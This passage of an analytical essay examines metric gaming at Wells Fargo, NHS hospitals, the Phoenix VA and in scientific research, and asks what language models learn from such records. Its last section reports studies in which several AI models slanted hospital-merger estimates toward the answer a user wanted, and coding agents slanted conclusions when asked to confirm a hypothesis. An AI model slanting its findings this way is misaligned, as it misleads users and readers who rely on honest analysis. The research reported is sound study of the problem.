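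It is still disputed how many of the flagged accounts were unauthorised. The consultants looked for patterns of use, and a typical sign of simulated funding is a transfer of exactly the minimum deposit followed by no activity. A customer who opens a savings account, puts in the minimum and forgets about it leaves the same pattern. Wells Fargo said the total probably included some properly authorised accounts, and Tim Sloan, who succeeded Stumpf, wrote that the analysis erred on the side of the customer.

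The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulator's finding was also lower than the consultants' count. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees had opened "hundreds of thousands" of unauthorised deposit accounts and applied for "tens of thousands" of cards, over a slightly longer period. If "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to a million, the confirmed deposit accounts would equal 13% to 65% of the number flagged. If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 to 100,000, the figure for cards would be 4% to 18%. These ranges depend on that reading of two vague phrases, and the regulator may not have tried to find every case.

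The U.S. Department of Justice says that the bank opened "millions" of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts or products. This is more than the regulator's number, but the two are consistent because the department's figure covers 2002 to 2016 and includes other products, such as debit cards. Asking the owners of a random sample of flagged accounts whether they had agreed to them would do more to establish how many were unauthorised than further analysis of transactions.

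The reviews covered checking and savings accounts, credit cards and lines of credit, but not debit cards, which were the largest category in the cross-sell metric. Among deposit accounts, the first count included only those with signs of simulated funding, so it missed accounts that never held any money. FTI Consulting, the data firm that worked on the directors' report, could not tell which of those empty accounts lacked the customer's consent. A separate review flagged about 528,000 bill-payment enrolments, but the bank gave no total for calculating a rate. The reviews did not look for accounts that customers had reluctantly agreed to. The 2.1% rate may therefore be too high for unauthorised accounts of the kinds reviewed, and is probably too low for gaming as a whole.

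Unused products, many of which customers had agreed to, distorted the published cross-sell metric much more than the accounts flagged in the first review did. FTI Consulting calculated that removing every flagged account and every empty account would have lowered the metric by at most 0.04 in any quarter, less than 1% of its value, partly because the bank usually closed empty accounts within 90 days. But the Justice Department reports that up to 10% of the accounts in the metric had gone unused for a year. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11, of which 0.04 came from adding a money-transfer product to the calculation and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year.

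### What 5,300 dismissals measure

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between January 2011 and March 2016. Stumpf told the Senate committee that the bank had more than 268,000 employees, so the dismissals were about 2% of the workforce, or 0.4% a year. Most accounts of the scandal use these two numbers, but 268,000 is the wrong denominator because many of those employees never worked in a branch or had a sales goal.

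According to the directors' report, the Community Bank dismissed about 1% of its employees each year. That was about 1,000 people, which implies a workforce of roughly 100,000. But at least 30% of employees left every year, so if the bank replaced them all, some 250,000 people worked there during the period. The dismissal rate among everyone who had the chance to game the metrics is again about 2%.

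When executives saw the 1% figure in 2013, they took it as good news. Matthew Raphaelson, who was in charge of the sales goals, wrote that it was "mind boggling to me it's so low". The directors pointed out that the figure included only employees the bank had caught, and that dismissing 1% every year meant more than 1% had been breaking the rules over time.

Other figures suggest that the true share was higher, but not by how much. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016. That would be about 9% of the 250,000, but a referral is only an allegation. The 5,300 excludes thousands of employees who received a lesser punishment or resigned before their investigation ended.

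The number of flagged accounts isn't enough to work out how many offenders there were either. If all of the first 2.1 million accounts were unauthorised and the dismissed employees had opened every one, they would have opened an average of about 400 each. A banker making nine sales a day would reach 400 in about nine weeks. A few thousand prolific offenders could therefore have produced the total, but so could a much larger number of occasional ones.

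The number of dismissals also depended on how hard the bank looked for misconduct. Dismissals and resignations over sales misconduct rose from 61 in the second quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013, when the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practice. Stumpf (2016) testified that the bank did not proactively analyse simulated funding across its branches until 2013. Better detection must explain some of the increase, though the earlier fall in funded accounts suggests that gaming was increasing too.

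### Penalties and the end of the asset cap

The city attorney of Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo in May 2015, and the bank settled with the city and two federal regulators in September 2016. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), the penalties were $100 million to the Bureau, $35 million to the federal regulator of national banks, and $50 million to the city and county. Wells Fargo announced that month that it would end its product sales goals, and Stumpf resigned in October. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to end criminal and civil investigations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*).

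The longest restriction came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets, according to *Fed lifts Wells Fargo's asset cap, citing progress from sales scandal* (Schroeder and Anand, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2025) removed this cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an outside firm had reviewed the changes. Other requirements remained until 5 March 2026, when the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole enforcement action. Sloan, who left in 2019, sued for about $34 million in pay that he said the bank had wrongly withheld, and lost, as Law360's *Wells Fargo Beats Ex-CEO's $34M Back-Pay Lawsuit* reports.

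### How much corporate fraud anyone detects

Wells Fargo's practices went on for more than a decade before the public learned of them, and other companies' misconduct may never come out. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a 2023 paper by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected. This share is hard to estimate because counts of known fraud depend on both how often companies commit fraud and how often somebody finds it. A historical accident allowed the economists to separate the two.

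Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud became public in 2001. Andersen collapsed the following year, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to examine the old accounts closely, as did regulators, investors and journalists. Frauds that had begun under Andersen therefore became much more likely to be exposed, even at companies with no connection to Enron.

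Suppose that a share *f* of companies were committing fraud before the collapse, both among Andersen's clients and elsewhere. Let *d* be the usual chance of detection and *e* the chance under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies caught is then *fd* among other auditors' clients and *fe* among Andersen's. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *f*:

*fd* / *fe* = *d* / *e*

If the scrutiny exposed every fraud, *e* is 1 and the ratio equals the usual detection rate. If it missed some, the usual rate is lower than the ratio. The economists found a ratio of about one third and concluded that at most about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud (broadly, misleading investors) in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

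The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the Enron scandal makes that easy to doubt. The economists argue that the two groups were similar before the collapse. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often, a ratio of one third would mean that half of all frauds normally come to light. The 10% estimate would then fall by about a third, though a large share of fraud would still be hidden.

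The estimate counts companies, so it doesn't measure how many employees or accounts were involved at a bank like Wells Fargo. It also leaves out some kinds of gaming, since a bank could push useless accounts on its customers without misleading investors. Wells Fargo pushed such accounts and also misled investors. The Justice Department found that from 2012 to 2016 the bank failed to tell investors that its cross-sell metric included many unused or unauthorised accounts.

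If the estimate is right, 10% of large companies commit fraud in a given year and a third of them are eventually caught. News stories and court records will then identify about 3.3% of large companies as fraudulent. The other 6.7% will look honest, and will make up about 7% of the companies with a clean record. More news coverage of the known cases adds no information about the companies that nobody caught.

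Companies whose misconduct has not been detected publish text about themselves that conceals it. Wells Fargo's account records are private, but its annual reports are public, and those for 2012 to 2016 referred readers to statements that the bank started from what customers needed. The 2014 and 2015 reports described the cross-sell metric as a count of products "used" by households, although executives knew that many of the products counted were not used. A language model could learn from the later settlements that these statements were misleading, but it would have only the company's own account if the misconduct had never been caught.

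Reliance on detected cases also skews what a model can learn about consequences. Nearly every corporate fraud described as fraud in public text was caught, often leading to fines, dismissals or prison. If two-thirds of frauds escape detection, a model that learned the odds from these accounts would greatly overestimate the chance of getting caught.

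## Hospital and ambulance waiting-time targets

English hospitals and ambulance services came under heavy pressure to shorten waits in the 2000s. They often gamed their targets without breaking any rule, whereas most of the gaming at Wells Fargo broke the law or the bank's own rules. Hospitals and ambulance services also treated many patients faster, and it is hard to tell the gaming from the faster treatment in the records.

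### The targets and the sanctions behind them

The National Health Service (NHS) provides tax-funded care through organisations called trusts, which run hospitals, ambulances and other services. From 2001 the government gave English trusts a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The rating drew on about 50 kinds of target, but a few counted most. Managers of badly rated trusts faced public shaming and could lose their jobs, while the best trusts earned more freedom from central control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet production targets.

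From December 2004, the government required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. It lowered the target to 95% in November 2010. Ambulances had to reach 75% of Category A calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes.

### Evidence of real improvement

The eight-minute target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts still met it for only 40% of calls. It became a key target for star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported meeting it for nearly 70% of calls. In emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, although more people were coming in.

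The other countries of the United Kingdom had no star ratings. Official figures for March 2003 show that hardly anyone in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. This suggests that the sanctions had some effect, but trusts supplied much of the data that the government used to rate them, so the figures alone cannot show how much of the change was real.

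Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77% of patients in a national survey reported this. Some of them may have misjudged the time. The survey figure had still risen from 69% two years earlier, which is evidence of real improvement because the patients had no target to meet.

### Gaming within the rules

Bevan and Hood collected examples of gaming from inspectors, auditors, doctors' surveys and a parliamentary committee. In many of them the recorded times were accurate:

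- Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the period in which the government measured emergency waits.
- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The clock started later, and the ambulances could not answer other calls.
- A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency. Some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.
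- General practitioners had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices refused to book appointments any further ahead.
- One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

The classification of ambulance calls is harder to judge. The share of calls that trusts logged as Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. A trust could improve its figures by moving slow calls out of the category or easy ones into it, but honest trusts could also have interpreted a vague definition differently. The range shows that trusts had an opportunity to game the target, but it is weak evidence of how many did.

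### Corrected times and adjusted lists

Other trusts changed their records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine NHS trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of these adjustments by following established but incorrect procedures, while others appeared deliberate. The following year auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting at three and reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19.

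From these studies, Bevan and Hood conclude that between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. The lower figure comes from the three trusts out of 41, and the higher one from the third of ambulance trusts. Both are shares of organisations, and the share of records that were false could be much smaller. The figures also leave out most of the lawful gaming. Nobody audited the data systematically, and Bevan and Hood suspect that the government preferred not to look.

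The government has pledged to restore an 18-week standard for planned treatment in England by July 2029, as The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) notes. According to the Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026), the government is unlikely to achieve any of its NHS goals. Hospitals that cannot meet a target by treating people faster have the same motive to game it as they did in 2003.

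### What a spike below the limit can reveal

The evidence against the ambulance trusts came partly from the distribution of their response times. Where nobody had altered the times, the number of calls fell unevenly but gradually as response times got longer. The altered data had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it, much like the pattern around the pass marks in New York's Regents exams.

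The method Dee and colleagues used on those exams also works for ambulance calls. If the rest of the response-time curve predicts 50 calls in the eighth minute and 40 in the ninth, but the log has 80 and 10, about 30 calls have been moved from the ninth minute to the eighth, inside the limit.

A spike in recorded times at the limit can have more than one cause. Staff may have worked faster as the limit approached, in which case the times are accurate. Rounding can also produce a spike, but it draws times from both sides of the number and should produce other spikes at round numbers without targets. If a trust had instead reclassified its late calls, there would be a shortage of calls above the limit without a matching excess below it.

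Knowing how the work is done helps to choose between these explanations. An ambulance crew can drive faster, but it can hardly time its arrival for the last few seconds of the eighth minute, so a sharp spike there suggests that recorded times were altered. Hospital staff have much more control over when a patient leaves the emergency department. Many departments employed people to watch the clock and installed computer systems that changed the colour of a patient's name after three hours.

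### Fewer deaths under the four-hour target

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied the spike in waiting times at the four-hour target, using 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. By then a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency visit.

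Most of the spike seems to reflect real waiting times rather than falsified records. Accurately recorded times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, and deviations from this pattern suggested that staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Someone careful could falsify times without failing this test by varying the last digit. But 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, which suggests that altering times was not easy, since they could have avoided fines by doing so.

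To estimate waits without the target, the economists fitted a smooth curve to waits shorter than 180 minutes or longer than 400 minutes, and used it to fill in the range between. They found that the target cut the average wait by 7 minutes across all patients and by 21 minutes for those in that range. Patients who left before the limit because of the target left 59 minutes sooner on average. Dividing 7 by 59 implies that the target moved about 12% of all visits across the limit, far more than the miscoded records could explain.

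The harder problem was to find out what the target did to treatment and survival. Patients with longer waits tend to be sicker, so moving them into the fourth hour raises the rates of admission and death among people who leave in that hour, even if nobody's treatment changes. Gruber and colleagues allowed for this with a weighted average:

*expected rate* = *ρE* + (1 − *ρ*)*L*

*ρ* is the share of the fourth-hour patients who would have left before the limit anyway. *E* is the rate for such patients without the target, and *L* is the rate for patients who would have left after the limit. For example, if *ρ* is 60%, *E* is 30% and *L* is 45%, the expected rate from the mix of patients alone is 36%. The economists attributed any difference between the expected and actual rates to the target.

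Admissions were 4.6 percentage points higher than expected, an increase of 12%. The extra admissions brought no significant increase in procedures or time spent on the wards, so the economists think many were made only to stop the waiting-time clock. This gaming raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%.

The 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points, or 14%, lower than expected. After a year, the reduction had shrunk to 3.1%. The economists estimated the cost at about $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming the benefit lasted one year.

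The result depends on the assumption that doctors did not pick healthier patients to move. Patients who moved were similar in age to those who did not, and had slightly worse records of past illness, which would make the estimate too low. However, doctors can see things that the data leave out, so these checks do not rule out the possibility that they picked healthier patients. The estimate also leaves out any effect of the staff and computer systems that hospitals added in response to the target, because there were no systematic data from before 2004.

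Faster treatment probably explains the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. Waits and deaths both fell most for the most serious diagnoses, although admissions rose no more for those patients than for others. The target led to fewer extra admissions when wards were crowded, but it reduced deaths by about as much. The economists acknowledge on VoxEU that these comparisons between groups are not causal. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* summarises a separate study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death within 30 days for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours. That study was observational too, but its result is consistent with faster treatment reducing deaths.

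### The hidden waiting lists in Phoenix

Staff at a hospital system for military veterans in Phoenix, Arizona, made patients' waits look shorter than they were. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wanted patients to get appointments within 14 days, and the results counted towards managers' awards and pay rises. According to an interim report by the VA Office of Inspector General, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), a sample of 226 new patients waited an average of 115 days, but official data gave the average as 24 days. About 84% of these patients waited more than 14 days, compared with 43% in the official data.

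Most of the unrecorded waiting time came before the system began counting, which it did only when staff created an appointment or put the patient on the electronic waiting list. Staff often did neither for months. About 1,400 veterans were on that list in April 2014. The inspectors first found 1,700 others who were waiting but not on it, and later raised this number to more than 3,500.

The VA Office of Inspector General's final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), gives how many staff the inspectors asked about each practice and how many described it.

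| Practice | Staff who described it | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the next free date as the date the patient wanted | 30 of 40 | A wait of zero days |
| "Fixing" appointments with waits over 14 days, or receiving instructions to | 11 of 34 | A shorter wait for the same appointment |
| Printing or receiving patients' details on paper for later scheduling | 28 of 55 | No wait until someone entered the request |

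These practices broke VA policy, and a national memorandum had warned against many of them in 2010, but not everyone who used them knew that. Ten of the 30 schedulers who entered the wrong date said they had been taught to, and only about 53% of primary care schedulers had finished the required training. Some senior staff understood the effect on reported waits. Phoenix's chief of primary care wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" after a doctor at another VA system asked how Phoenix had cut its wait for new patients from 238 days to seven.

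A whistleblower alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. The inspectors reviewed the cases of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not conclusively say that delays caused the deaths. They also opened investigations at 93 VA sites and concluded that manipulation was prevalent across the system. They chose those sites because of allegations, so the results do not give a national rate.

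### What an imitator would learn from the records

The inspectors' reports describe the conduct, in places so closely that they are almost instructions. A language model could learn from them how to produce a recorded wait of zero days, and also that the practice was forbidden and put patients at risk. The hospital records include no explanation or criticism of the practice.

A system trained on English emergency records to recommend admissions would treat a wait approaching four hours almost as a medical reason to admit, because doctors admitted more patients at that point. The records don't show which admissions were made only to meet the target, and some of the hurried decisions probably saved lives. Deleting every record in the spike near four hours would therefore remove good decisions along with the gaming.

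In Phoenix, 66% of primary care appointments for existing patients in the 2013 fiscal year had a recorded wait of zero days. Some of those patients got the date they wanted, so at most 66% of the appointments had a false zero. If at least 76% of the zeros were false, more than half of the appointments had a false date. An AI system that accurately imitated this record-keeping would then enter a false date more often than not, and developers who selected for short recorded waits would make false dates more common.

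The kind of record would determine what the imitator copied. A log of every keystroke would record demonstrated conduct, because it would show the scheduler finding a free slot, leaving the program and entering that date as the one the patient wanted. In the finished database the conduct is concealed, because only the date appears. Seven schedulers and supervisors in Phoenix described shortening the recorded wait by booking a new appointment on top of an old one. The software did not log the old appointment as cancelled, so the record showed only one ordinary-looking booking.

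## Scientists who fabricate data or select their results

Most of the false results in schools, banks and hospitals stayed in private databases, but scientists publish theirs. Universities and funders judge researchers largely by their publications, and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Some researchers respond by inventing data, and many more by reporting only the analyses that gave the results they wanted. Language models are trained on research papers, so their training data can include the fabricated and selected results themselves.

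### Degrees of misconduct

Fabrication means making up data or results. Falsification means manipulating materials, data or results so that the research record is wrong. Questionable research practices are milder, and include leaving a failed study unpublished, citing only work that agrees with one's own, and presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the data as if it had come first.

The boundary between fabricating data and selecting results depends on intent, which is hard to see from outside. A chemist who drops an odd measurement may be removing a faulty reading or an inconvenient one. Researchers seem unsure where the line is. In the surveys that Fanelli (2009) reviewed in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, scientists were more willing to admit modifying results to improve the outcome than reporting results they knew to be untrue.

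### How p-hacking produces a false result

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Many fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so a single test of a useless treatment has a 5% chance of a false positive. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below the threshold.

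Suppose a researcher gives volunteers a pill that does nothing and measures 20 outcomes, such as sleep, memory and grip strength. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Related outcomes tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the chance of at least one false positive lower than 64% but still higher than 5%. If the paper lists all 20 tests, readers can see that chance alone would produce about one success. The researcher could also require a p-value below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), which lowers the chance of at least one false positive to just under 5%. But if the paper mentions only memory, with a p-value of 0.03, readers can't tell it from an honest study that tested only memory.

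Journals that print only significant results can make p-hacking much more common in print than it is among researchers. Suppose 1,000 teams test treatments that do not work. If 100 teams run 20 tests each and report the best one, and the other 900 run one test each, the journals will publish about 64 papers from the p-hackers and 45 from the honest teams. The p-hackers, who are 10% of the teams, will have written 59% of the papers. In the data-share formula, *a* is 0.64 and *b* is 0.05. The example is extreme because none of the treatments works. If some did, honest teams would get significant results more often and the gap would narrow.

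### What scientists admit

Seven of the surveys in Fanelli's analysis asked scientists about their own conduct. Between 0.3% and 4.9% of respondents admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data or results at least once, and the pooled estimate was 1.97% (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). Response rates averaged about 42%. The estimate was lower, at 1.06%, for questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification".

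Fanelli thinks these figures are too low, because scientists have much to lose by admitting misconduct and no reason to admit it falsely. Among biomedical trainees at one Californian university, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would select, omit or invent data if it would get them funding or a publication. The gap is large, although the second figure measures willingness rather than conduct and includes selecting data, which is less serious than inventing them.

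Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) report higher figures from a Dutch national survey in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They emailed 63,778 invitations and received answers from 6,813 researchers in all fields. They could calculate a reliable response rate only for the eight institutions that supported the survey, where it was 21.2%. An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data or results in the previous three years, and 4.2% had falsified them. An estimated 8.3% had done at least one of the two (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 10.3%), about four times Fanelli's figure.

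Part of the difference may come from how the Dutch researchers asked. They used a randomised response technique, in which chance partly determines each person's answer, so that a "yes" incriminates nobody. In a simple version, respondents toss a coin, tick "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If a share *p* of them are guilty, the share *y* who tick "yes" is

*y* = ½ + *p*/2, so *p* = 2*y* − 1

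If 52% tick "yes", the estimate is 4%. Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less accurate, because the calculation doubles any error in *y*. If one more respondent in every 100 ticks "yes" by mistake, the estimate rises by two percentage points, which is a lot when the true rate is a few per cent.

Indirect questioning may also be unreliable. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) compared what people admitted about cheating in online dice games with what they had done. Two common variants of randomised response did not reduce misreporting. In a small survey of British biologists, *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, nobody admitted fabrication when asked directly. Indirect questions raised the estimate for plagiarism from 1.1% to 4.2%, but gave an impossible negative rate for taking other people's ideas.

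The Dutch rates for fabrication and falsification add up to 8.5%, and the rate for either is 8.3%, so only about 0.2% of respondents did both. One would expect more overlap, since a person willing to invent data is probably also willing to alter them. The confidence intervals are wide enough for this to be chance, but mistaken answers would produce the same pattern. The survey is good evidence that misconduct is not confined to a handful of people, but weak evidence that it has become more common since 2009.

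### How common the milder practices are

Gopalakrishna and colleagues asked directly about 11 questionable practices, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("always"). For at least one practice, 51.3% of respondents gave a score of 5 or more, which the researchers counted as frequent. Keeping inadequate notes (14.5%) and supervising junior colleagues too little (15%) are closer to carelessness than to gaming. Among the practices closer to gaming, 17.5% of respondents often failed to submit valid negative studies for publication, 17% often said too little about a study's flaws, and 14% often cited selectively to support their findings or convictions.

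Researchers who felt more pressure to publish were more likely to report frequently engaging in questionable practices, and those who expected reviewers to notice fabrication or falsification were less likely to report having done either. These are correlations, but pressure and weak checks also accompanied gaming in Atlanta's schools and at Wells Fargo.

Other surveys give very different totals, mainly because they count different things. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) found that 88% of respondents had used at least one of ten practices. A meta-analysis of 43 surveys and 23,228 researchers, which EurekAlert! (2025) summarises, gives 12.5% for questionable practices and 2.9% for fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A survey's wording can also make an admission easier. *Researchers on research integrity*,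 a survey in Europe and the United States, told respondents in its introduction that questionable practices might happen unintentionally and were not misconduct.

*Questionable Research Practices* (Fanelli, Voodla and colleagues, 2026), the newest synthesis, pooled 20 surveys and ranked practices by how often researchers admitted to them. Researchers most often admitted choosing among analyses or control variables, citing selectively, withholding details of their methods, and forming hypotheses after seeing the results. Explicit fabrication, falsification and plagiarism were among the least often admitted. Practices that leave information out were more common than those that add or change it. Fanelli and colleagues caution that many of the most common practices are legitimate in some circumstances, so the most frequent may not be the most damaging.

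They also warn against using the share of researchers who have ever engaged in a practice as a measure of how often it occurs in the literature. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* They surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in four other countries, and concluded that involvement in questionable practices was widespread but systematic use was not.

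### Why scientists report more misconduct by colleagues

In 12 surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12% of scientists knew of someone who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. This is seven times the rate of confession, but the two figures do not have to conflict. If 1.97% of scientists are guilty and a respondent knows the work of *n* colleagues well enough to notice, the chance of knowing at least one guilty colleague is

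1 − (1 − 0.0197)ⁿ

With eight colleagues, it is 14.7%. Many people can also report the same offender. One survey limited this double counting by questioning only one researcher per department about the previous three years, and the rate was 5.2%.

Some of the gap probably also arises because people hide their own misconduct and tend to think themselves more honest than their peers. Some also accuse colleagues of things that do not count as misconduct. In one study, 24% of the cases that respondents described fell outside the US federal definition. Reports about colleagues show that misconduct is more widespread than official cases suggest, but we cannot convert them into a rate without knowing how many colleagues each respondent could observe.

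### From guilty people to affected papers

For training data, the share of papers matters more than the share of people. Suppose a share *m* of researchers fabricate or falsify data during some period, each of them in *j* papers. If every researcher's name is on *n* papers, each paper has *A* authors, and no affected paper has more than one offender, then

share of papers affected = *mjA*/*n*

If the Dutch estimate of 8.3% is right, and each offender has one affected paper, about 4.6% of papers would be affected, assuming nine papers per researcher and five authors per paper. If everyone wrote alone, the share would be 0.9%. The numbers of papers and authors are only illustrative, but they show that the percentage of offenders in a survey can be well above the percentage of affected papers, and that co-authorship increases the share of the literature affected by one person's misconduct.

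Direct evidence from papers gives lower figures. Fanelli cites two from before 2009: 8 of 800 papers submitted to *The Journal of Cell Biology* contained improperly manipulated images, and 0.02% of papers in PubMed, a biomedical database, had been retracted for misconduct. *Indirect measurement of research misconduct among Iranian postgraduate students of medical sciences* reports that retractions for misconduct have increased more than tenfold since 1975. EurekAlert! mentions estimates that there should be 20 times as many retractions as there are.

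| Measure | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud confirmed by the US government | 0.001% to 0.01% | Scientists |
| Retractions for misconduct, before 2009 | 0.02% | Papers in PubMed |
| Improperly manipulated images | 1% | Papers submitted to one journal |
| Admitted fabrication, falsification or alteration, ever | 2% | Scientists in seven surveys |
| Estimated fabrication or falsification in three years | 8.3% | Dutch respondents |
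| Frequent use of at least one questionable practice | 51.3% | Dutch respondents |

The rows have different denominators, but they differ by too much for that to be the whole explanation. If 1% of published papers contained fabricated or falsified results and journals retracted 0.02% for misconduct, 49 out of 50 of the bad papers would remain unretracted. Detection by colleagues does not make up for the missing retractions, because in the surveys that asked, respondents said someone had acted in only about half of the cases they knew of.

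Surveys of scientists also don't work well for counting the output of paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship of them. A customer who bought authorship might truthfully deny fabricating data. One mill can also produce many papers, so the number of dishonest people is a poor guide to the number of false texts.

### Clusters just below the threshold

P-hacking can leave a pattern like the spike at 65, the passing score, on New York's Regents exams. A p-value of 0.049 is barely stronger evidence than one of 0.051, but if researchers adjust analyses that narrowly miss the 0.05 threshold until they pass, too many published values will fall just below it. Researchers have reported such clusters in psychology and economics journals.

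A rise in the number of p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 suggests that somebody adjusted the analysis to get a significant result (p-hacking), because p-values from honest analyses should not become more common as they approach 0.05 from below. A shortage of p-values above 0.05 is not enough to show p-hacking, because journals may have rejected those papers.

This check misses other kinds of p-hacking. The researcher with the useless pill might run all 20 tests and report only the smallest p-value. That value is more than two and a half times as likely to be close to zero as to be close to 0.05, so fewer published results would fall near the threshold than near zero, as happens when an effect is real. A cluster is evidence that researchers adjusted near misses, but a literature without one could still contain many selected results.

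### What a language model reads

A p-hacked paper conceals how its result was found. Researchers might run 20 tests, for example, and report the one significant result as if it came from the only test. From many such papers, a model could learn to write that the researchers expected an effect on memory and found one, with a p-value of 0.03. It would not learn how to run the other 19 tests, because the papers don't mention them. A full log of the analysis would show all 20, but researchers usually publish at most the final version of their code.

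Many textbooks and articles also explain p-hacking, often in enough detail for a reader to copy it, and they nearly always condemn it. Retraction notices describe particular cases, but copies of the original papers elsewhere on the web may carry no warning. A model can therefore learn to condemn p-hacking and still repeat p-hacked results.

### Do AI systems p-hack?

Several groups tested AI systems as data analysts in 2026. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, created artificial price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. By the end of the period, the mergers had raised prices by an average of 4.17% across all departments. The effect built up slowly, so a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2%.

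Researchers gave 14 language models data on hospital mergers with one of three requests. The neutral request asked for the effect of the mergers. In the second, the user wanted to show that the hospitals had raised prices, and in the third, that they had not. The researchers also used a version of the data relabelled as shops, and collected 2,160 responses in total. When the user wanted to show no increase, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than they did for the neutral request. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording often shifted the most.

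Part of this trade-off may come from how Allen and Peterson measured it. They divided the fall in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate, so a drop from 2% to 0.5% scores 0.75. A weak model that finds no effect under any wording scores zero, which counts as perfect stability. A critic could also object that "I want to show" invites a one-sided case. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model may present its findings charitably, but its estimates should stay the same. That is a fair standard for a tool people use to find out what is true.

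Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran the coding agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on real data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 human teams had studied the same question with the same data, and researchers' prior views on immigration had predicted both their choice of analysis and their conclusions. Giving the agents such views did not meaningfully change their estimates or verdicts. Explicitly asking them to confirm the hypothesis substantially changed Claude Code's written conclusions but not its estimates, and had little effect on Codex.

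If only the conclusion is slanted, a reader can check it against the numbers. But if the analyst chose the numbers to suit the client, as the models seem to have done with the hospital data, the reader needs to know which other analyses were possible.

Without pressure, the agents did not seem to hunt for significant results more than people do. Alizadeh and colleagues counted 1,058 statistical models in Claude Code's 20 runs, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. Yet 76.8% of Claude Code's results were not significant, against 58.5% for the human teams and 60.8% for Codex (giving each run or team equal weight). But the human teams were in a study of how analysts differ, so they may have had less reason to seek significance than in their ordinary work.

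An agent can also produce a doubtful finding by doing what the user asks. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared all the pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, a link between higher education and fewer leisure activities with a p-value of 0.019. If there had been ten variables, and so 45 pairs, a result at least that strong would turn up by chance about 58% of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Claude Code said it had searched every pair, so a careful reader could discount the finding. But if the user copied only the last sentence of its answer into a report, the report's readers wouldn't know about the search.

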